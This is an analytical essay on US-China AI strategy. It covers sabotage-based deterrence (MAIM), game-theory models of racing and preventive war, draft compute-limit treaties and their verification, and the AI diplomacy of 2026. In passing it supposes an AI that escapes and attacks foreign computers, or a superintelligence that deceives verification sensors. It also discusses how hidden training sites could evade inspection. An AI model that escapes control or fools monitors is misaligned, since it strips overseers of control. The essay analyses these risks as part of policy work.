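Stokes's plan resembles MAIM in its methods, but its trigger is a Chinese breakthrough that would put China ahead. He would use sabotage to help the United States outpace China, whereas MAIM is supposed to restrain both countries. China would gain nothing by holding back under this threat, because the United States would keep developing its own AGI.

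RAND researchers have been moving away from threats of sabotage. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would rely on making the American AI industry better able to survive an attack.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

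The name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, and Wildeford and Delaney list seven features of nuclear deterrence that MAIM lacks or might lack, including an unmistakable trigger and a retaliatory strike that is almost certain to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison unfair, since they offered the parallel mainly as a teaching aid. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens revenge after an attack, while under MAIM it threatens to stop a rival's project before it is complete, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also argue that MAIM would have to hold for only some years, until the two sides had better ways to check on each other.

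That answers some of the seven objections, such as whether an attacked country could retaliate, but not Mazarr's complaint that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence became stable when neither side could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, each side must remain able to strike first and must leave its own projects vulnerable to the other.

Under MAIM, a government threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project, which it could do without killing millions of people. That makes the threat easier to believe than a threat to destroy cities. It is also easier to defy, because no prize is worth losing every major city, whereas a government might well risk a few hundred billion dollars' worth of data centres for a chance of lasting dominance.

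MAIM must also work before the dangerous capability exists. The first Soviet atomic test surprised Washington in 1949, yet the two countries still had time to build stable deterrence afterwards. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out that a state which finished its superintelligence before it was attacked might be able to block the attack. A rival that noticed a few months late would be able to threaten only war.

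## What do formal models say about when to deny, race or hold back?

A state that expects to fall behind a rival can attack, race or wait, and the best choice depends largely on what would happen if it waited. Political scientists and economists have built formal models of this choice, in which each side assigns a payoff to every outcome and picks the option with the highest payoff. The models are useful for finding out which assumption an argument depends on, but they can't settle what Washington or Beijing should do, because nobody can measure the real payoffs. Four of them lead to very different recommendations, mainly because they are built on different assumptions about the rival.

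### War to prevent a loss of power

War harms both sides, so two states that agree on who would probably win ought to prefer a deal that reflects those odds. One reason they sometimes fight anyway, according to Fearon (1995) in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, is that a state whose power is growing can't bind itself to keep today's deal once it is strong enough to demand a better one.

Suppose a rising state and a declining state divide something worth 1 every year. Each year the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The declining state would win a war with probability *p*₁ this year and *p*₂ from next year on, and the winner keeps everything for good. Fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by *c* in every year from then on. The declining state values a payoff next year at *d* times the same payoff now.

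If it fights at once, the declining state expects *p*₁ − *c* a year for ever. Since 1 + *d* + *d*² + … adds up to 1/(1 − *d*), that is worth (*p*₁ − *c*)/(1 − *d*). If it waits, the rising state will offer it just enough from next year on to make war not worthwhile, which comes to *p*₂ − *c* a year. To buy peace now, the rising state can also hand over the whole of this year's prize, worth 1, but no more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + *d*(*p*₂ − *c*)/(1 − *d*). The declining state fights if war is worth more, which simplifies to

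*p*₁ − *d* × *p*₂ > (1 − *d*)(1 + *c*).

Fearon writes the condition in terms of the rising state's chances and a one-off cost of war, but it is equivalent.

With *p*₁ = 0.5, *d* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.2, fighting now is worth 3 to the declining state. If its chance of winning will fall to 0.45, peace can be worth up to 3.25, so the two sides can make a deal. If its chance will fall to 0.40, peace is worth at most 2.8, so it attacks. The threshold is near 0.42, so a fall of eight percentage points is enough to cause a war.

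The declining state in this example fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even though it doesn't expect an invasion and neither side has misjudged the other. Fearon's historical case is 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to push Austria too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Chinese leaders could likewise fear an American superintelligence without expecting an American attack, if they thought it would let Washington dictate terms over Taiwan or trade.

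The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in two yearly steps of five percentage points, instead of one step of ten, peace now holds because the rising state has two years to compensate its rival. It gives the rival 75% of the prize in the first year, 70% in the second and 20% from then on. An intelligence explosion is dangerous in this model because it could bring years of change too quickly for the states to renegotiate.

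Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same logic covers several kinds of war. Fighting becomes unavoidable when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. In his version of the example, the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps those savings. If the rising state also loses 0.2 a year by fighting, peace holds until the declining state's chance of winning falls to about 0.02, rather than 0.42. A leading state that let its rival have most of the benefits of peace could therefore grow much stronger without provoking an attack. But the rival would have to believe that this generosity would last, which would be hard to believe of a state that owned a superintelligence.

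If superintelligence gave the rising state a decisive strategic advantage, the declining state would get nothing from next year on. Peace would then be worth at most 1 to the declining state, and war would be the worse choice only if it caused losses of more than 0.4 a year. A nuclear war would surely cause greater losses than that, but sabotage might not. However, the model overstates what sabotage can achieve, because it assumes that fighting settles the dispute permanently. An attack that delayed an American project by six months would only postpone the shift in power.

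Powell also describes a reason to fight that doesn't depend on a shift in power. If deterring a rival for ever costs more than a war would destroy, at least one side may prefer to fight now. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of staying ready indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. If two very patient states together spent 10% of their resources on deterring each other, a war that permanently destroyed less than 10% could look worthwhile to one of them. A war between nuclear powers could easily destroy far more. Still, both outpacing and one-sided denial could require heavy, indefinite spending, and a government that got tired of paying would have a motive for more drastic action.

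### Which side is declining?

If the United States outpaces China, Beijing faces a shift in power against it. If Chinese leaders thought an American project would cut their chance of winning a conflict from 50% to 40% within a year, they would do better to attack first, by the numbers above. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument in this way and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash thought the chance was low in absolute terms.

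Denial can remove a motive for war or create one. If China is catching up, the United States is the declining state, and chip controls that let it fall only to 45% instead of 40% take away an American reason to attack. But if the two countries are evenly matched and would stay that way, the same controls could push China from 50% to 40% and give Beijing a reason to attack. A ban that preserves the existing balance is therefore safer than one that upsets it. By that standard, the controls since 2022 have been fairly safe, because they seem to have kept the American lead from shrinking without widening it much. Amodei's plan to widen the lead significantly within three to five years would be riskier, although spreading the change over several years reduces the risk.

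In Fearon's model, both sides can see the shift in power coming. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make and may be able to hide. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If they can't, the state may be tempted to build in secret and present them with a finished weapon. Rivals who know this may attack without conclusive evidence, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

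Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't arming. A very effective threat deters most states from arming, so a larger share of those still under suspicion are innocent. This is awkward for supporters of MAIM, who want the threat of sabotage to be as effective as possible. The threat would work best against AI projects that everyone could see, where it was least needed.

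Limited denial does better in *Hedging for Better Bets*, which models a declining state that doesn't know whether its rival is hostile. If the declining state contains the rival somewhat, without going to war, a hostile rival has less to gain by pretending to be friendly. Friendly behaviour then becomes better evidence of friendly intentions, and the declining state can accept even a large shift in power. On this account, moderate chip controls could make Chinese cooperation more credible, but only if they are mild enough that a friendly China would keep cooperating.

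### Racing to the precipice

Neither Fearon nor Powell considers the danger that the new technology will harm its owner. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) put this danger at the centre of their model in *Racing to the precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a skill level, drawn at random from 0 to a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 to 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

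If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1. More enmity makes a team more willing to give up safety for a better chance of winning. So does having more rivals, because a team's precautions only matter if it wins, and with many competitors it probably won't.

If everyone knows everyone's skill, only the best two teams matter. A leader ahead by *Δ* can maintain a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, again up to 1. With full enmity, the runner-up would take almost any risk to avoid losing, so the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The table applies these rules to teams with skill between 0 and 1 and averages the results over all possible skill levels.

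| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows the teams' skills | Chance of disaster if everybody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 61% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know where they stand. Teams that know the race is close take minimal precautions, and those that know they are far ahead don't become careful enough to make up for it. Doubling the range of skill among teams reduces the danger as much as halving their enmity, because a team that is much better than its rivals doesn't need to take risks to beat them.

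This model gives some support to Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead makes development safer. It also supports denial, which can widen the lead or remove a competitor. But denial may make the two sides more hostile. Suppose that chip controls increase the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The level of safety that the United States can maintain falls from 0.6 to 0.5, so the controls make a disaster more likely even though they widen the lead. Removing China from the race would still leave three leading American companies competing with one another, though presumably with less enmity.

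These results assume that the first team wins everything and that cutting precautions is the only way to speed up. If the second team can still build its own AI a few months later, losing is less bad and teams have less reason to take risks. A government that can speed up by buying more chips has an alternative to cutting precautions, at least until its rival buys more too.

### The suicide region

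*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that two rivals won't hold back from launching an AI they both know is dangerous, and that greater danger won't make them more cautious. A disaster would hit both countries whoever launched the AI, so a state can't protect itself by letting the other go first.

In Tan's model, a state that launches gets the prize if the AI is safe, suffers ruin if it isn't, and pays for the project either way. A state that waits while its rival launches gets little or nothing if the AI is safe, and suffers the same ruin if it isn't. The expected loss from ruin appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when the state compares them.

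Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, the prize is worth 10, ruin is worth −100 and the project costs 1. Launching is worth 8 − 20 − 1 = −13. Letting the rival launch is worth −20, so launching is better by 7. If ruin were worth −1,000 instead, the payoffs would be −193 and −200, and launching would still be better by 7.

With the original numbers, a state does better by launching than by coming second if the prize is above 1.25, but it expects launching to do more good than harm only if the prize is above 26.25. In the range between, which Tan calls the "suicide region", a state launches an AI that it expects to do more harm than good. If the loss from ruin is 1,000, the upper limit rises to about 251 and the lower limit stays the same, so a worse disaster widens the region.

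Under nuclear deterrence, a state that can strike back after an attack can safely wait, so a more destructive war makes attacking first less attractive. Tan sees no equivalent for AGI, because the follower would be too completely dominated to retaliate if the leader's system worked, and would be ruined along with everyone else if it failed. Fearon himself, writing in 2025 in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argued that a country's nuclear forces would probably survive a rival's superintelligence. If so, the follower could still retaliate, which would help it deter an attack and leave it with much less to lose by coming second.

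The bigger weakness is that Tan compares launching only with being beaten to it, and leaves out the possibility that neither state launches. If both wait, they avoid ruin and each gets 0. In the example, launching is then better than waiting only if a state thinks its rival is more than 65% likely to launch. If ruin counts as a loss of 1,000, that figure rises to 96.5%, so the size of the disaster matters a great deal once a state thinks its rival might hold back.

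Tan discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that reaches this more hopeful conclusion, with restraint being stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the model describes the time before a race, whereas in a race already under way each side should expect the other to launch. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the advice depend on whether the race has begun. Rendall and colleagues judge that China hasn't yet decided to race to superintelligence, which would put the United States and China in the period before a race.

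The model becomes still bleaker if each side believes it is the more careful one. Suppose a state thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. With ruin at 100, its expected loss from coming second is now 30 instead of 20, so it would launch even if the prize were worthless. A greater danger makes it keener to go first. Amodei holds a belief of this kind, since he expects that Chinese projects would risk losing control where American companies wouldn't. It fits his view that the United States should stay ahead of China and slow down only as far as its lead allows.

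Tan's remedies change the payoffs. One is to make whoever launches an uncertified AI forfeit a large deposit. This might work for companies, but applying it to a superpower would require an authority able to collect the deposit. Another is to share the prize. With the numbers above, eliminating the suicide region would require giving the follower about 49% of the prize. A smaller share would still help, but a winner with a newly gained decisive advantage could refuse to share, which is the commitment problem Fearon described.

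Reliable monitoring can make a race safer or more dangerous. A leader that knows its rival can't launch for a long time has no reason to hurry and can properly weigh the dangers of its own AI. This is an argument for denial, since chip controls could hold the rival back that long. But when both sides are close to launching, the one behind can see from monitoring that it is about to lose, and may launch an unsafe system first. Denial that slows a rival but still lets it get close would only delay this crisis.

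### Changing the payoffs

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the payoffs they think advocates of racing have in mind, then revise them in three steps. They use the numbers only to rank outcomes.

| Argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The starting view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Race |
| A race is more dangerous than advocates admit | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Race |
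| The winner might not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Race, unless the rival is certain to hold back |
| Cooperation has further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Do as the rival does |

In every row, both sides do better if both hold back than if both race. The rows differ on whether a state should race if it expects its rival to hold back.

The first revision lowers the value of a mutual race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five dangers of racing: loss of control of an AI, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a breakdown after many smaller disruptions, and a gradual, unintended transfer of power to machines. Technical work on controlling AI would deal with only the first. Speed also hampers that work, because researchers have half as long to study each generation of models if progress is twice as fast. Discovering that a model is dangerous does little good if competition prevents anyone from stopping.

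This is a strong argument about how bad a race would be, but it doesn't change what either side should do. A state still does better by racing, whether it expects its rival to hold back (4 rather than 3) or to race (1 rather than 0).

The second revision lowers the value of racing alone. Dominance might require being many steps ahead of a rival rather than one, and a rival can prevent such a lead by stealing models or sabotaging data centres. The third revision raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation reduces the dangers of AI and may also make war less likely. Holding back becomes clearly better than exploiting a rival's restraint only after this revision. The game is then a trust dilemma like the one in *The Manhattan Trap*, and a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will.

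Much therefore depends on that rise from 3 to 5, for which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer the least support. They explain why cooperation would be valuable but don't address how likely it is. If inspectors missed a lot of cheating, mutual restraint might be worth only 2, and both countries would race again. Other changes to the final row would also alter the result.

| Change to the final payoffs | Best choice |
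|---|---|
| Racing alone is worth 6 instead of 3 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Mutual restraint is worth 2 instead of 5 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| A mutual race is worth −1 instead of 1 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |
| Racing alone is worth 6 and a mutual race −1 | Do the opposite of what the rival does |

The third change fits the view that human extinction would be worse than domination by a rival, a possibility that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote but don't pursue. Someone who holds that view should not race, even against a rival who is certain to race. The last change turns the dilemma into a game of chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will never back down. A government in that position would gain by sounding determined to win, even if it privately feared a race.

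None of these tables includes denial, but we can add it by changing the payoffs. Suppose chip controls leave China less able to take advantage if the United States holds back alone, which raises that American payoff from 0 to 0.5. Suppose they also make the United States more likely to win, which raises the value of racing alone from 3 to 4. In the final version, these two effects cancel out, and the United States would still need to see more than a one-in-three chance of Chinese restraint before holding back itself. Denial encourages American restraint only if it does more to protect the United States from a Chinese race than to improve its own chances of winning one.

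### Where the models conflict

Tan disagrees most directly with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum about how the rival will behave. Tan has each state assume that if it waits, the other will launch. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that would race no matter what, because they don't think such a rival exists. They argue that when one country races, its opponent becomes more likely to race too. If they are right, a government can't treat the odds of Chinese restraint as fixed when it chooses a policy, because its choice will change them. American preparations for a race that China hasn't entered could move both countries from the situation Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe to the one Tan describes.

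In these models, the effect of information depends on what states learn. Debs and Monteiro find that peace prevails when states can see one another's military investments, since confirming that a rival has no secret project removes a reason to attack it. But Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take more risks when they know how they compare. A state that learns its rival's researchers are almost as good as its own has a reason to hurry. The ideal inspector would therefore report whether a forbidden project exists but not who is ahead, though a state that opens its data centres to inspection may find it hard to reveal so little. The EA Forum's entry *AI race* also warns that teams who learn that ignorance is safer may become secretive, which would make it harder for them to trust one another.

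The conflict over leads is harder to resolve. Armstrong and colleagues show that a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful, which favours both outpacing and denial. In Fearon's model, a lead that grows too quickly provokes an attack, so the leader might be destroyed before it could use the extra time to be careful. Fearon notes that a rising state may even have reason to limit its own strength or give some away, as European powers sometimes did by letting rivals make compensating gains. An American government that took both models seriously would widen its lead slowly, if at all, and offer China a large enough share of the benefits to make waiting worthwhile.

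## Could the United States and China agree on a limit and verify it?

An agreement to hold back would do little for either country if the other could cheat undetected. Mutual containment would therefore need a limit that outsiders can measure and inspections that both countries could tolerate. No such agreement exists, but researchers have outlined what one might contain, and in September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on AI risk.

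### What the limit would cover

Ideally the limit would apply to dangerous capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training, and tests can find a dangerous one only once the model exists. Governments could instead limit training compute, which is only a rough guide to capability but is easy to define and calculate in advance. They could also limit and track the chips, which inspectors can count.

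Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would limit AI training and verify compliance. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
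| Below 10²² FLOP | No restriction |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would start at a level of training compute below what companies were already using in 2025. DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below existing levels, so navies had to scrap dozens of large warships.

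Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the lower threshold in a week and the upper one in two years. The draft lets anyone own that many without supervision, but larger clusters would have to be kept in declared facilities. Each country would have 120 days to locate its clusters and submit a register of them, which it would then update every 90 days.

Inspectors would next have to check what the chips were doing. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. With 2025 methods, training a model required chips to exchange far more data than running one did, so slow cables between chips could restrict a data centre to running existing models. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

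The United States and China would govern the agreement together, and each could veto any decision. Either could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But both governments would have to consent to these inspections, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other side would have to rely on its own spies to learn more.

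The draft allows force as a last resort. If a country kept working towards superintelligence, members could move from sanctions to cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes, and all members would agree in advance not to treat these steps as aggression. Mutual containment would therefore ultimately depend on the same threat as MAIM, but with an agreed limit and better evidence of who had broken it.

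### Why arms control is rare

Governments often race to build weapons when an agreed limit would leave both sides as safe and save them money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could always let inspectors see enough to catch any cheating. But a visit to confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also show how best to attack the base. A deal needs inspections that reveal enough to expose cheating without making the inspected state much weaker, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

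Their model gives the amount of detection a deal needs. A state that has promised not to arm can be trusted to comply only if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

Here *k* is the cost of a secret attempt to arm, *λ* is its chance of succeeding within one period, and *G* is how much better off the cheat would be if it succeeded than if it were caught. *τ* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the total amount the deal saves the two sides, and *δ* is the weight they put on the next period.

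Suppose that *δ* is close to 1, *λ* is 0.1, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10. If *G* is 50, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to prevent cheating. If *G* is 100, the chance has to be 89%, and if *G* is above 110, even certain detection isn't enough. If the prize is as large as a decisive strategic advantage, preventing cheating would therefore require either excellent inspection or an agreement that is worth a lot to both sides. People who expect a race to end in war or loss of control think *S* is enormous, so they have more reason to hope an agreement would hold than people who expect to win safely.

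Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three periods that account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the Gulf War because it feared the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and this helped bring about the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have shown how weak its forces were, but the great powers were able to limit large warships because spies could count them without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

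AI looks like a poor candidate by this standard. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies and found that arms control almost always fails in a "dead zone" of technologies whose military and civilian versions look alike and which are used throughout the economy and the armed forces, such as drones and cyber weapons. Inspectors have to look closely to tell the versions apart, and because the technology is so widely used, they find other secrets wherever they look. Nuclear technology's military and civilian versions are also hard to tell apart, but it has few uses, so countries can let inspectors in without exposing much else.

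### Do checks on chips avoid the problem?

Checks on chips avoid part of this problem. A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a huge building and a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. Counting the chips inside would show how much compute a country has without revealing how its models work, and power and network meters would show little more than whether the chips were training a model.

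Checking a particular training run exposes far more information. Under MIRI's draft, developers would have to show inspectors all the code and data for any run above the lower threshold. This would do less damage because the permitted runs would be small and would use only methods that both governments had already approved. If a looser limit allowed training close to today's frontier, Chinese inspectors would need to examine the methods that American companies most want to protect.

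Even a simple register of chips has military value, since it is a list of targets. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a country that broke the agreement would know that others could disable its chips. China might not see it as one, because it has much less compute to spare and an equally detailed register would expose it more.

Chips that reported their own use could eventually replace most inspectors. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes hardware that sends computation totals to its owner and to an international agency modelled on the IAEA. But owners could probably defeat the security features of current chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop features that could withstand a government trying to cheat secretly, and in late 2025 they saw no sign of significant progress. Until such features exist, verification would need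 on-site inspectors.

### What inspectors could miss

Small hidden sites are hard to find, but training a model at one is slow. The table combines the MIRI researchers' views on detection with their assumptions about how fast H100s can train a model.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | How hard to find | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | Time for a run 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Quite difficult | 4 months | 320 years |
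| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 4 months |

A country could therefore exceed the limit within days at a site its rival might never notice. But the low limit provides a safety margin. If superintelligence needed a training run 1,000 times larger than the limit, a country trying to build it would need tens of thousands of chips, which would be much harder to hide.

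Estimates of China's chip stock are so uncertain that inspectors might struggle to notice if its register left out a fairly large number of chips. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips alone spans more than a million H100-equivalents, so inspectors couldn't detect an omission of 10,000 from the total.

Better training methods would be a more serious problem than hidden sites, because they would steadily shrink the safety margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 1,000 times the permitted compute today would fit under the limit in a little over six years. Some advances come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the estimated rate.

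Aguirre would let the international agency lower the limit as methods improve. That could work for a few years, but a limit that fell by two-thirds a year would drop from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in five years. Sixteen H100s could perform that much computation in three days. Inspectors would then have to supervise small businesses and eventually home computers.

Scher and colleagues would instead ban the research itself, including work on more efficient training for general-purpose models, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other narrow uses would be exempt. To check compliance, the two governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, place auditors in some organisations, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this conceivable. The research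 ban would still be the weakest part of the agreement, because a few people can work on an idea without doing anything visible to satellites.

Progress in AI has since weakened the draft. It assumes that the models of August 2025 couldn't do much to advance AI research, so governments could let people run them with light supervision. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could do a substantial share of the research, inspectors would have to control how people used them as well as how they trained them, which would be much more intrusive. METR's finding that AI accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic suggests that models have reached this point or are very near it. Inspectors would then need to know what millions of running models were working on, and nobody has shown how to do that without reading users' data.

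### How a leader could reassure its rival

Until a limit is in force, the leading country has to reassure its rival in other ways. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince China that it wouldn't use superintelligence to destroy China's independence, even if it could. This is an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem.

A promise is credible only if the government making it would lose more by breaking it than it would gain. If an aggressive American government valued dominance at 100 and the reputation it would lose by breaking its word at 5, the promise would not restrain it. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to. Spending money to show good faith doesn't help either. An aggressive government would have even more reason to spend it than a peaceful one,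 since doing so would give it time to reach a position from which it could dominate everyone. Even if a president sincerely meant to keep the promise, a successor might not.

Patell and Guest suggest making aggression harder to carry out. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and close the loopholes that let presidents delay reporting covert operations. Presidents could appoint officials known for restraint. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. A determined president could get around any one of these measures, but together they would mean an aggressive plan had to get past more people who might object.

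Their more speculative ideas would give the rival something firmer:

- **Escrow.** The United States would keep many of its chips in a third country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if America attacked.
- **Active shields.** American weapons would be built so that they could fire only after an attack, or could not operate inside another country's borders.
- **Automatic degradation.** Sensors that detected an American first strike would shut down important American assets, such as the power supply of military data centres.

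Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today. Verification is a problem here too, because China would have to be sure that the United States wasn't building unrestricted weapons or AI somewhere else. A superintelligence might also find a way to deceive the sensors.

Weak measures could still prevent a war if the rival is uncertain. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that superintelligence can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to crush China. They would see a 15% chance of being crushed. If they would go to war over any risk above 12%, they would attack. But if American measures reduced the last estimate from 50% to 30%, the risk would fall to 9% and they would wait, even though they would still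 be far from certain of American good intentions.

### Would China accept second place?

Even if China felt safe from conquest, it might refuse to be permanently behind. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China won't accept a deal to pace AI development that leaves it permanently behind, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal.

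The same limit for both countries wouldn't necessarily make them equal. Scher and colleagues say their agreement would give up America's technological lead, but it would also let companies keep running models they had already trained. Because it would ban the training China would need to catch up, the present gap would become permanent. To make the offer attractive to China, the United States might have to share some of its existing models or let China train a few comparable ones before the limit took effect.

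Throttling China's AI development, most obviously through chip controls, would make refusing a limit less attractive. Suppose Chinese leaders value an equal limit at 4 and an unrestricted race at 5, because they expect to catch up. They will refuse the limit. If throttling reduced the value of racing to 2, they would accept. But if they thought the United States would keep throttling China after it signed, the limit might be worth only 1 to them, and they would refuse again. Throttling can therefore serve as leverage only if the United States is willing to give it up, which makes it hard to combine with Amodei's plan to widen the American lead.

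MIRI's draft includes such an exchange. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but non-members could not. Sales of chipmaking machines would still need both governments' approval, because a country might use the agreement to build up its factories and then withdraw. China would regain access to foreign chips but not to the machines for making its own, and might consider that a bad deal.

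The usual objection to pressure is that leaders who give in to one threat can expect more, so they have strong reason to make their country less vulnerable before the next one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Threatening to cut off chips that China has already decided to do without would give the United States little leverage.

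Chinese officials may also distrust superpower arms control. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how the United States and the Soviet Union built up nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

The objection is right about the long run, but leverage can still be useful now. China is still short of compute, so Washington's bargaining position is probably better today than it will be once Chinese chipmakers catch up. But pressure will help produce a limit only if it comes with a specific offer, and so far the United States has tightened its controls without publicly making such an offer.

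### What the two governments have agreed

The talks in 2026 have been about managing incidents rather than limiting AI. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, he and President Trump agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and to open a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The name is misleading, because the White House said both sides would now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It was unclear what would count as an incident, or what either side would have to tell the other.

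Both governments announced the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If an American AI escaped and attacked Chinese computers, a prompt call might stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for an act of war. But a country that was secretly training a superintelligence would have no reason to disclose it through the channel.

Before the leaders met again in November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

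BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Without a definition, they can't have agreed on a level of AI capability that neither country may reach.

Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. At one point he said the principle covered "any military decisions" and at another only major operations. The second version would exclude much of what autonomous drones and cyber weapons do. Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower agreement in Lima in November 2024, which China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) describes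 as requiring human control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment includes a way to verify it, and a government could keep both while building superintelligence.

Xi's reported remarks were broader than Bessent's account. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. Each position suits the country that holds it, because the United States is ahead and has more to lose from a limit, while China has more to gain from slowing the United States down.

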